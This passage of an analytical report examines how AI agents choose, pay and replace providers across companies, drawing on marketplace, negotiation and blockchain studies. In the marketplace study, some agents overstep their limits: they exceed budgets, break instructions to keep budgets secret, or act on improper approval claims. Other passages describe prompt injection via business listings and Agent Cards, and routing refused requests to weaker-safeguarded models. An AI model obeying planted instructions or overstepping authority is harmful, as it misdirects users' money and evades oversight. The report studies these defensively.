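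In 2026, California's financial regulator, the DFPI, fined Yotta $1 million for telling customers that their accounts were insured, and required it to inform them about a "possible recovery" from the CFPB's fund. In July, Lineage Bank, another of Synapse's four banks, agreed to a consent order with the FDIC, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026). No payment to customers from the CFPB's fund appears to have been reported by October 2026.

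### Which condition failed first

| Condition | UDDI registry | Change Healthcare | Synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared description of the case | Standard entries, but no guarantee that suppliers used the same interface | Met; the law prescribes formats | Failed; outsiders could not interpret the ledger |
| Provider that can be found and identified | Easy to find; nobody checked the entries | Met; rivals were well known | A buyer came forward, then withdrew |
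| Authority that can be passed and withdrawn | Outside the registry | Failed where insurers had not enrolled the new clearing house | Disputed; Evolve said it could not decide whom to pay |
| Affordable acceptance test | Outside the registry | Mostly met, through acknowledgements | Failed; recorded balances and cash did not match |
| Portable case state | Outside the registry | Failed for some claims in transit | Failed |
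| Terms, payment and liability | Outside the registry | Missing unless a hospital already had a second contract | Failed; no rule for dividing the shortfall |
| Substitute with spare capacity | Outside the registry | Doubtful, because many customers needed one at once | No company was ready |

In UDDI's case, the second condition failed first. A program could find a supplier but had no good reason to rely on its entry, so the other conditions never mattered. If weak demand explains UDDI's failure, this conclusion would change, because companies might have avoided even a registry with reliable entries.

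The first obstacle for a hospital leaving Change Healthcare was getting authority to submit claims through a new clearing house. The new clearing house could read the claims but could not submit them until the insurer had enrolled it. A language model could have filled in the enrolment forms faster, but the insurer would still have had to accept them.

The banks were missing Synapse's case state in May 2024, but the acceptance test had failed earlier, when the recorded balances and the cash drifted apart. The CFPB alleged that Synapse had failed to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and to make sure those records matched the banks'. A daily comparison might have exposed the gap while it was small. Instead, a wrong record became the case state that everyone needed. The logbook that an insurer could demand from its assessor has the same weakness if nobody compares its entries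 with the garage's bookings.

These three cases are a poor basis for estimating how often switching fails, because they were chosen for having failed. A hospital that moved its claims to a second clearing house in an afternoon would not have made the news. The order of the failures is also a judgement made in hindsight. Each case lacked several conditions at once, and seven conditions this broad could fit almost any breakdown. A stricter test would be to use the conditions to predict, before an outage, which companies in a group could switch.

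The hospital survey comes closest to providing such a group, because a third of the hospitals that answered did not describe switching as difficult. If they were more likely than the others to have had a second contract and enrolments in place before 21 February, that would be better evidence for the conditions than another account of a collapse.

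## Experiments on agents that choose, hire and hand over

Unlike the three cases above, experiments also let researchers count successes. Researchers can run the same delegation hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. But most experiments don't involve separate companies. One team usually sets up all the agents, so nobody signs a contract or pays for a mistake, and agents have rival interests only when the team gives them opposite goals.

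### Which offer an agent accepts

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at Microsoft, describes a simulated market where customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. The customers wanted a Mexican meal or a contractor's services, with one or two extras such as parking. Each customer's agent searched a directory, questioned businesses, received offers and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

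A purchase had value only if it included everything the customer had asked for. The agent's score was that value minus the price, so even a cheap meal at a restaurant without the required parking was a loss. When the directory supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for all customers. They did worse when they had to run their own keyword searches, but the commercial models still did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras.

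Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When the first search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was tested at its minimal reasoning setting, so it could probably do better. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but did not choose better.

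The order in which offers arrived affected the models' choices much more than the order of the search results. The stronger models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the list. But every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor, where it accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

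Accepting the first offer saves time and does no harm when the offers are equally good, but the agent loses out when a better one arrives later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps explain the poor results with long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

An agent that accepted the first reply would defeat the insurer's switching rule, because it would miss a better assessor whenever that assessor was slower to answer. Assessors would also have more reason to invest in fast replies than in good inspections. The insurer could instead hold all offers until a deadline and have an ordinary program rank them by price and past results.

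Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate the customers' agents by filling their descriptions with false credentials, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors or text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The false instructions often caused GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulating business. Newer models may resist manipulation better, but the insurer cannot choose the model that its assessor uses to hire a parts buyer.

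The agents in this market had no memory of earlier purchases, so cheating could not damage a business's reputation. An insurer with an approved pool could compare past estimates and expel a member. The experiment is therefore closer to open selection, and its results probably overstate how hard it is to choose within a pool.

### Screening Agent Cards for manipulation

Software considering an unfamiliar assessor could first have a second model read the assessor's Agent Card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested this safeguard with nine models as judges. Without tools or memory, each judge labelled cards benign, suspicious or malicious. The team defined ten kinds of manipulation, intended to influence the choice of agent, misdescribe what the agent does or conceal either attempt, and compared the judges on three sets of cards.

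| Cards | Manipulated or untrustworthy | Genuine | Caught, worst to best judge | Caught by GPT-5.5 | False alarms by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the test by a language model | 260 | 0 | 25.8% to 92.3% | 92.3% | Not measurable |
| Real cards that the team altered | 600 | 60 | 33.7% to 97.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% |
| Real cards as found on the internet | 28 | 282 | 82.1% to 100% | 89.3% | 5.0% |

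The cards written for the test were all malicious, so a judge that called every card malicious would have scored 100 per cent. Results on these cards show how much the judges differ, but not whether any of them would be useful. For the altered set, the team made ten manipulated versions of each of 60 genuine cards and kept the originals for comparison, so a judge could do well only by recognising what had changed.

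The real cards as found are the most realistic set, and two human reviewers decided which of them were untrustworthy. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 untrustworthy cards but also rejected 45.7 per cent of the genuine ones, or about 129 companies. The catch rates for this set are not directly comparable with those in the other two rows, because a verdict of "suspicious" was enough to count as a catch here, while in those rows a card labelled malicious counted as caught only if the judge called it malicious.

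The false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent comes from one card out of 60, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Even if the rate is accurate, false alarms would often outnumber correct rejections. If 10 cards in 1,000 were manipulated, GPT-5.5 would catch about 10 of them and also reject about 17 of the 990 genuine cards. Of the real cards as found, 9 per cent were untrustworthy, and 25 of the 39 that GPT-5.5 rejected were untrustworthy.

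Screening is still worth doing because the judges took only 1.1 to 16.9 seconds per card, and an insurer with several candidates can manage without an honest one that is wrongly rejected. A wrong rejection does more harm if that company is the only assessor free that week.

The tests measure whether a judge recognises manipulation in a text. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not test whether a working claims service would have hired the company, or whether a company with an honest card does good work. The insurer therefore learns almost nothing from a passed screen about the success rate it needs for the switching rule.

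### When one side has the better negotiator

After choosing an assessor, the claims service has to agree a price with it. The two companies may use models of different quality. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured what this costs the side with the weaker model. They had agents haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price, which GPT-4o had estimated.

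The researchers first used DeepSeek-R1 as both buyer and seller, then replaced it on one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two smaller Qwen models. The comparison covers 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing. Weaker sellers received 6.9 to 14.1 per cent less than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weaker buyers paid 1.1 to 2.1 per cent more.

These are percentages of the sale price, so the percentage effect on the seller's profit is larger. If a product costs the seller 80 dollars and normally sells for 100, a price 14 per cent lower cuts the profit from 20 dollars to 6. The average sale in the comparison was worth about 1.4 million dollars, so a few expensive items probably dominate the results. An assessment fee of 120 euros leaves much less money to negotiate over.

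In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees honoured them.

Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time, with the same people and goods, but did not carry out the deals made in them. In two of these markets, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20.

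The people with the weaker agent did not notice. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. An insurer that reviewed its agent's deals one at a time might be as satisfied with poor terms as with good ones. It would do better to compare the fees with what other assessors charge for similar work.

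All the agents in that experiment came from one maker. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a standard supply-chain economics problem. A seller whose goods cost it 30 a unit bargained with a buyer who could resell them for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The two had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and earned nothing if they failed.

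Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations. In the core set of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible joint gain. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, where perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. After the experiment's assumed deduction for delay, only 66.2 per cent of the gain was left. A round between agents takes seconds, so this loss matters mainly if a person has to approve each offer.

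The division of the gain depended heavily on which company had made the model. When both sides used the same model, the buyer kept an average of 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. When top models from different makers negotiated, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. Alibaba's top model kept only 27 per cent as a seller, although it was about as good as its rivals at finding deals with a large joint gain.

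A stronger model therefore has a clear advantage over a weaker one from the same family, but not necessarily over a different maker's model. In the switching rule, the extra fee F may reflect which model the new assessor uses to negotiate, as well as the cost of its work. A price list in the pool's framework contract would remove this problem.

The two experiments tested different kinds of instruction, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much a company can gain by instructing its agent well. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively, an instruction about tone, had no statistically significant effect on prices once it allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number that set how much value a deal lost for it with each round of delay, and both agents knew both numbers. This number accounted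 for 90 per cent of the variation in the division of gains that their design could explain.

The agents in Liang and Xu's experiment also had nobody else to turn to if bargaining failed. An insurer with five approved assessors can turn to another one, and should be able to get a better price by saying so. The experiment therefore leaves out an important benefit of being able to switch providers.

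### Deals that lose money or break a limit

Some agents accepted deals that would lose them money, although Liang and Xu had told both sides to refuse them. One side accepted such a deal in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

Ordinary software could catch these mistakes on the seller's side, because the seller's profit is the payment minus 30 for each unit. If an agent is about to sell 50 units for 1,400, the program can calculate that they cost 1,500 and stop the deal. Liang and Xu left out such checks to see how the models behaved without them, so 19.2 per cent is not an estimate for a service that uses them.

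A check on spending is just as important. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget 11.8 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 6.3 per cent of the time. Better negotiators also overspent, GPT-4.1 in 2.2 per cent of cases and o3 in 2.7 per cent. At o3's rate, an insurer that made 10,000 purchases a month would have 270 over the limit, unless its payment system refused them. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because the researchers included budgets below the seller's cost to see whether agents would walk away.

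A generous budget caused a different problem. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller's agent asked, despite instructions not to, and then paid more than the retail price. Others stopped bargaining as soon as the price was affordable. The largest and smallest average discounts across budgets differed by nearly nine percentage points.

This affects how the insurer should pass on authority. An assessor's agent that is told it can approve up to 800 euros of repairs may settle for a worse price than one told its limit is 500. The insurer could enforce the 800-euro limit in the payment system and give the agent a lower target based on usual prices. The agent would then have to ask for more when a repair really was expensive.

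### What goes missing between agents

Agents can also fail after they have agreed terms. Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied records of several agents working together and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025).

- Faults in the design of the system, for example when an agent loses the earlier conversation or does not know when to stop.
- Misunderstandings between agents, for example when one withholds information, ignores what another has told it or does not ask about an unclear request.
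- Poor checking, for example when the agents stop too early or approve work that is wrong.

The first assessor's failure to tell the insurer about the courtesy car would belong to the second group. In each system in the study, one developer had designed the agents to cooperate. An assessor that has just lost a customer has less reason to help, so misunderstandings could be more common between companies, but the taxonomy does not measure how much more common.

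The bargaining experiments include milder cases of lost information. In Project Deal, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agents worked from interviews of less than ten minutes and could not ask their owners further questions. In four deals in Liang and Xu's experiment, GPT-4o-mini entered the unit price in the field for the total payment. A format check would have accepted these entries because they were valid numbers. The researchers could correct the deals because they had the whole conversation, which a company taking over a case might not receive.

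*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) proposes a measure called contextual transaction cost for moving information between agents. It is named after the transaction costs that Coase and Williamson described. The measure is a weighted sum of six items: time and computing, the handoff itself, facts lost in summarising, changes of meaning, checking, and governance.

In the dented-car claim, the first assessor might have promised a courtesy car "if the repair takes more than three days". A summary could leave out the promise, or it could say "courtesy car promised", which makes the promise unconditional and is harder to notice because nothing appears to be missing. In the switching rule, careful checking raises R, the cost of re-checking, while an unnoticed error lowers pC, the new provider's chance of success.

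Liu simulated 8,000 office tasks under seven ways of organising agents. He also recorded real models repairing software, reviewing legal documents, answering questions about long texts and summarising research. Arrangements that copied human teams often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information. Agents did better when they worked from a shared record that was durable and open to inspection.

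His measure of success partly builds in this result. He multiplies the quality of the work by the probability of success, then divides by one plus a weighted cost, which includes the contextual transaction costs. A single agent with a quality score of 0.80, a success rate of 0.90 and a weighted cost of 0.20 would have an efficiency of 0.72 divided by 1.20, or 0.60. A team of agents might raise quality to 0.85 and success to 0.95, but at a weighted cost of 0.50. Its efficiency would be about 0.54, even though it did better work. Whether the single agent is preferable depends on the weights, which would differ between a medical claim and a scratched bumper.

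A shared record still plausibly helps, because a successor that can read the original entries does not depend on anyone's summary. This supports the case for the logbook that the insurer could require from its assessors. But one person designed Liu's systems and could give every agent access to everything. When the agents belong to different companies, somebody has to host the record, decide who may read it and keep personal data from those who don't need it.

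### Stopping an error and tracing its source

A later agent may catch a bad handoff before it causes a bad result. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens over A2A and two other protocols. They wrote 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. Both tasks in a pair had the same goal, agents and tools, but in one, a properly admitted agent did something it had no authority to do, such as claiming an approval it could not grant.

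In many conditions, the improper step succeeded at the point where it occurred at least 90 per cent of the time. How often it went on to affect the outcome ranged from 7.1 to 100 per cent. In the team's example, a payment agent receives a false message that a batch of payments has been approved. The agent may release the batch without checking, or it may look for evidence of the approval and keep the payments on hold.

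The team also tested a guard that checks, at important handoffs, whether the sender has authority for what its message would cause. In finance tasks with one of the models, the guard reduced the rate at which improper steps led to harm from 65.5 to 31.2 per cent. Agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, which an insurer would have to weigh against the reduction in harm. A rate of almost a third is still too high for payments that nobody can reverse.

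Investigators needed more than the protocol's own logs to find the agent at fault. The researchers used a score that falls when an investigation blames an innocent agent or misses a guilty one. The score averaged 29.7 per cent with the protocol's logs alone. It rose to 95.5 per cent with linked records showing which agent received each message, whether that agent relied on the message and what it did next.

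The experimenters could see inside every agent, whereas companies in a dispute would have to hand over logs that might be used against them. The result is a good argument for making linked records a condition of joining a pool, but it provides little evidence about whether companies would keep those records honestly.

### Replacing a provider in the middle of a task

None of these experiments moves a half-finished case from one company's agent to another's. They come closest to the dented-car switch when agents choose a new provider or pass results along a chain. They do not test whether a successor can find out what the first assessor promised, or whether the garage ends up with two bookings.

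Researchers could start a useful test with invented claims and assessors that run on different models. They would stop the first assessor at a random moment, sometimes before it had booked anything and sometimes after. Half of the successors would receive a logbook, and the other half would receive only the original photographs and policy terms. The researchers would then count lost promises, duplicate bookings, hours of delay and minutes of human help.

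About 200 cases in each group would probably be enough for such a test to detect a difference if successors lost a promise in 20 per cent of cases without a logbook and in 10 per cent with one. A harder version would use two real companies, each with its own staff, records and contract. The first assessor would then have to give up a paying customer, and the second would have to decide whether to accept liability for work it had not seen.

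## Traces of delegation between companies on the public internet and blockchains

Companies that delegate work to one another's agents may leave traces that outsiders can count. An assessor might publish an Agent Card, take payments on a public blockchain or collect ratings in a public registry. Researchers measured all three in 2026. Each trace covers only one step of a delegation, so a large count is not yet evidence that one company handed a case to another's system.

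### Agent Cards on the open web

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues scanned 36.1 million domains and found 310 cards. They took the domains from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, an organisation that copies much of the public web. Their software requested a card from each domain and discarded error pages, unrelated files and cards that lacked one or more of the eight fields that version 1.0 of A2A requires.

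These choices probably make the count too low. A scan of registered domains can miss an agent at a subdomain, such as agents.example.com, and it misses every website not in the index. A card written for an older version of A2A may also lack a field that version 1.0 made mandatory.

On the other hand, one company can publish several cards, and some may belong to demonstrations. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues do not count publishers, or report how many cards carry a signature or how many require a login. Those last two figures would give a rough idea of how many of these agents are ready to work for strangers.

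The two reviewers judged 28 of the cards untrustworthy but called only one of them malicious. That card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent and included the instruction that the agent "should be the top recommendation".

The scan could not have found the arrangements companies are most likely to use for claims. An insurer that contracts with five assessors already knows their addresses, so the assessors have no reason to publish a card for everyone else. The insurer and assessors may also exchange claims through an older interface that doesn't use A2A. A fixed link or an approved pool can therefore handle thousands of claims without adding any cards to the count.

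Public cards matter most for open selection, because software can only choose a company it can find. A total of 310 is very small for this purpose, and would still be small if the true figure were ten times higher, because the cards cover every trade in the world. A card is also only an offer of service, and A2A does not publish the tasks that companies exchange.

### Payments on the Base blockchain

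Payments are better evidence of use, since somebody has to send money. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base, a public blockchain, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments totalled about $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

Nothing on the Base blockchain marks a payment as x402. The seller quotes its price over the web, and only the resulting transfer of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, appears on the blockchain. Ling and colleagues therefore counted USDC transfers that used a certain kind of signed authorisation and came through one of 30 known facilitators, the intermediaries that submit x402 payments. Dropping the second condition adds only 3.6 million transfers but raises the total value to $772 million. Some of that extra money may have gone through unlisted x402 facilitators.

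The number of payments between independent parties matters more. Common signs of fake trading, such as regular timing and identical amounts, do not help here because a genuine agent may also buy the same item at the same price thousands of times. Ling and colleagues instead traced where the money came from and where it went. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or an improbable pattern in their addresses, and sorted the payments into three classes.

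| Class | What the money did | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | It stayed in one wallet, or in a group of wallets that no money left | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | It moved within a linked group, though some of the group's money went elsewhere | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | It reached a wallet that the researchers could not link to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

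The clearest fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27.1 million times in November 2025. Because the payer and recipient were the same, these payments were not purchases from anyone else. All three wallets stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November.

Payments to a service called lnpay are an example of the internal class. A funding wallet put in $10,000 and supplied 337 other wallets with $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving wallet, which took in $415,765 and sent 98.34 per cent of it back to the funding wallet. Ling and colleagues do not call these payments fake, because a platform that manages wallets for its customers might record real purchases in a similar way.

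An operator that used the names t54 and lucyos provides an example of the unattributed class. It made 29.5 million payments, nearly all within its own group, but 272,779 went to wallets outside it. Those recipients may be real sellers, or wallets whose connection to the operator left no trace.

### Why the value of independent trade remains unknown

Ling and colleagues could set limits on the value of independent trade but could not calculate it. The upper limit, about $20.3 million, counts all payments except the fictitious ones. It includes payments classed as internal because some of them could represent purchases by a platform's real customers.

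The lower limit counts only unattributed payments to sellers listed in the main x402 catalogue, which came to $187,861. The other $12.6 million of unattributed money went to wallets outside the catalogue. Private services may own these wallets, or people may have been moving their own money.

The upper limit is 108 times the lower one, and the researchers conclude that blockchain records cannot narrow the range. The true amount could be even less than the lower figure, because a seller in the catalogue could have paid itself from a wallet that the researchers failed to link to it. If the lower figure is right, independent customers spent about 670 dollars a day on services that an outsider can name, which is less than the price of six damage assessments at 120 dollars each.

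Operators could make circular payments almost for free because the facilitators paid the blockchain's fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about a quarter of a cent per payment. A high payment count can also raise a service's position in public rankings. The number of payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging for each one on 1 January 2026. The number of paying wallets had already fallen from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December, while the average wallet's payments rose from 23 to 920 a month.

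The catalogue also has far fewer sellers than its number of offers suggests. Its 25,163 offers on Base direct payment to only 811 wallets, of which 249 had ever earned at least 10 dollars. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the offers, 474 still returned a payment request.

Wallet activity gives some sign of real demand for advertised services. Customers' wallets were much more active at some hours of the day than at others, whereas the wallets behind fictitious payments were active almost evenly around the clock. The customers' daily pattern suggests that people started much of this buying, even if software made the payments.

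In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) later counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, using data they collected on 3 August. The paper concludes that x402 has an active payment market, but it does not separate out payments within linked groups, so it does not show how many were between independent parties. It reports five sellers for every buyer and describes this as a broad seller base, although an operator paying many of its own wallets would produce the same ratio.

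### Why a payment for data is not a delegated case

Even if every payment were genuine, few would look like the delegation of a case. The average payment in Jin and colleagues' data is 5.5 cents, closer to the price of looking up a door panel than of assessing a car. Such a lookup is a tool call, which the insurer can repeat with another seller if the first disappears.

Payment and delivery also do not always occur together. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problem reports from developers of agent software, nine of which concerned payments. In one of the nine, a program kept the completed work available after the payment had failed, and in another, a seller's server rejected a valid payment.

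Purchases of data therefore fall outside the four-degree scale, which applies to delegated work. They could still be relevant to open selection, because an agent that found an unfamiliar seller and paid it without a person's approval would have completed two of the steps open selection requires, though with only a few cents at stake. The payment records do not show how the buyer found the seller, so they cannot show how often this happens.

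### Registered agents and their ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries in which software can look up unfamiliar agents. An identity registry gives each agent a number and can hold a link to a file that describes its services. A reputation registry stores ratings from other parties. The standard also specifies a third registry, for independent checks on an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working version of it. The paper studied the other two on three blockchains, from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

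| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers whose wallets share a first source of money with others | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left if those reviewers are excluded | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

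The second row implies that about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7 per cent, had a valid file listing a service. More than half of the Ethereum registrations had no link to a file at all. Many came in batches, with 446 transactions creating 15,607 registrations. Reserving an identity before launching an agent is legitimate, but the registry does not show whether an identity is merely reserved or belongs to a working agent.

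The descriptions are also repetitive. Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 different texts among the 98,702 agents with usable descriptions. Two-thirds of these agents advertised trading or related financial services in digital currencies. Each description is a claim by whoever registered the agent, and the agent's work usually leaves no public record.

Other studies suggest the same conclusion. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who found many registrations but little operation, and the better evidence was concentrated in a small group of agents. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 such agents but has descriptions for only some of them, because the other files were missing or unreadable.

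Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains by 3 August. The August count covers more blockchains than the May total and comes from a public interface that reports totals, so comparing the two would give a misleading growth rate. The interface showed 40,591 identities on Base, about 10,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found in the blockchain's own records three months earlier.

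### How far an insurer could rely on the ratings

An insurer would want an assessor's ratings to come from customers who had bought an assessment, but ERC-8004 lets anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator submit a rating, and evidence of a payment or task is optional. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent a USDC transfer of the kind that x402 uses.

The ratings do not share a scale either. Some reviewers use the field for a score out of 5 or out of 100, and others use it for a response time or an amount of revenue. Even ratings with the same label can mix scales, so their average may be meaningless.

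Anyone can also change an average cheaply. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating can move the average to any target t. The required rating is

(n + 1) × t − n × m.

An assessor with 20 ratings that average 60 could raise its average to 90 with one extra rating of 690 (21 × 90 − 20 × 60), because the registry sets no practical upper limit on ratings. If the maximum were 100, the assessor would need 60 false ratings of 100. A rating on Base typically costs about a quarter of a cent, so all 60 would cost about 16 cents.

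The standard's designers warn against using this plain average. They expect users to count only reviews from reviewers they have selected, or to rely on separate services that calculate more robust scores. According to Xiong and colleagues, the systems that would judge reviewers do not yet exist. An insurer could draw up its own list of reviewers, but its staff would then have to vet reviewers instead of assessors.

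A few people may also be behind many of the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first source of money. This test may flag too many reviewers, because one platform can fund wallets for unrelated customers, and Ling and colleagues do not accept shared funding as proof of a single owner. But reviewers in the flagged groups also tended to give many agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated rating than independent opinion.

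Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a payment or task with each rating. The x402 data suggest that proof of payment alone would be a weak safeguard. The lnpay group made 31.6 million payments, and all but $6,917 of the money that reached its receiving wallet went back to the funder. A dishonest reviewer could produce proof of payment just as cheaply. The proof would be more useful if it showed that the reviewer had paid an unrelated company and had not received the money back.

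ERC-8004 is therefore an early attempt at open selection that solves only part of the problem. An insurer's software could use the registry to find an assessor that nobody at the company knew, but it would have no good reason to prefer that assessor to any other.

### Jobs with the fee held in escrow

A few ratings lead to something closer to delegated work. On Base, 669 ratings quoted the number of an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments had gone to the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP). ACP uses a program on the blockchain to hold the customer's money until a job ends, an arrangement called escrow. Xiong and colleagues describe how a job proceeds:

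1. The customer opens a job, naming a provider, a budget, an expiry time and, optionally, an evaluator.
2. The customer pays the budget into escrow.
3. The provider does the work, and the evaluator may check it.
4. If the job succeeds, the program pays the provider, minus fees.
5. If the job fails or expires, the program refunds the customer.

ACP adds a place for an acceptance test and an automatic refund, both of which basic x402 lacks. If the insurer had paid its first assessor through ACP, it would have got the fee back when the job expired, but it would still have had to save the garage booking and the courtesy car on its own.

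The public record of a job shows little about the work. It also doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the provider, so the same record could come from a fixed link, an approved pool or open selection.

None of the steps passes a half-finished job to another provider. The customer would have to open a new job, and the new provider would start from scratch unless the customer had kept the case state. Researchers could look for such switches by counting refunds after which the customer soon opened a job with a different provider. The count would be too high, because some of those jobs would be unrelated, but it would measure switching more directly than the number of agents or payments does.

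### Automatic switching between model hosts

The nearest working example of switching in AI is a routing service for language models. Many companies, called hosts, run these models on their own computers and charge customers to answer requests. Several hosts may offer the same model, and the routing service, which sits between customers and hosts, can send a request to another host when one fails.

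According to OpenRouter's *Uptime Optimization*, the company's routing service tracks each host's response times, error rates and availability and uses them to decide where to send requests. If one host fails, the service tries another host of the same model by default. It moves to a different model only if the customer has listed one. A request can fail because there is an outage, the customer has sent too many requests, the text is too long for the model, or the provider refuses the content.

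Other products have similar mechanisms. Salesforce reports that its agent product, Agentforce, switches from OpenAI to a second model provider when OpenAI returns an error, and can switch back after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. Envoy AI Gateway's *Provider Fallback* describes free software that moves requests to another provider after a network error, a server error or a failed health check. The Hermes agent from Nous Research tries providers and models in the order its user has chosen.

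Most of these are approved pools. With Envoy and Hermes, the customer chooses the providers in the pool. With OpenRouter, the customer may never have heard of the host that answers, but OpenRouter has already connected it. Agentforce, as Salesforce describes it, resembles a fixed link with one backup, like stand-in processing for card payments.

Public data on how often these switches happen are scarce. OpenRouter's page explains the method but doesn't give the number of requests that move to another host. Sacra's *OpenRouter Data Driven Routing Moat*, a page written for investors, says the service covers more than 60 providers and 400 models, which indicates the size of the pool but not how often software switches within it.

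### Why model requests are easier to move than claims

Model requests are easy to move between hosts mainly because they are short and similar, and the host does not need to store anything between requests. The customer's software usually sends the relevant conversation with every request. If a host fails while the claims service is working on the dented car, the software can send the same conversation to another host and get an answer within seconds.

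Sending a request twice also does little harm. When a reply is slow, Agentforce can send a second request and use whichever answer arrives first. Salesforce may pay for both answers, but the duplicate request doesn't book a second inspection at the garage. The host usually returns only text and the customer's own software makes any booking, so there is no spending permission to withdraw from a host that fails.

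The contract is also simple. According to Sacra, OpenRouter charges the customer directly, so the customer needs no separate billing arrangement with each new host. An insurer would still have to consider data protection, because the driver's details could reach a host the insurer has never assessed. OpenRouter lets customers restrict which hosts receive their requests, but each restriction leaves fewer substitutes.

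The acceptance test is the weakest part because the software can detect an error message or a slow reply, but a fluent, wrong estimate passes. A claims service that relied on the same test would replace an assessor that stopped responding but keep one that regularly missed bent axles.

A routing service is also a shared dependency, like a computing supplier that two assessors both use. If the routing service fails, the customer can't reach any of the hosts through it.

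The insurer keeps the claim in all these examples. A host supplies the next piece of text and has no authority over the repair, so replacing the host does not transfer the case. The switching between companies is automatic, but under Tomašev and colleagues' definition of delegation, the host is closer to a tool than to an assessor.

One of the triggers, a model's refusal of a request because of its content, would be dangerous to copy into claims handling. A customer can arrange for the refused request to go to another model, which may have weaker safeguards. A claims service with the same rule could respond to an assessor's rejection of a suspicious claim by offering it to one company after another until one accepted it. A time-out is a reasonable trigger for an automatic switch, but when an assessor refuses a claim for a stated reason, a person should read that reason before the claim is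 sent elsewhere.

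## What organisations say they have deployed

The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts A2A, reported on 9 April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol, a year after Google announced it. It added that companies were using A2A in production in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. The announcement lists eight large technology companies among the supporters. It names no insurer or bank that uses A2A and gives no figures for how many tasks any company has sent.

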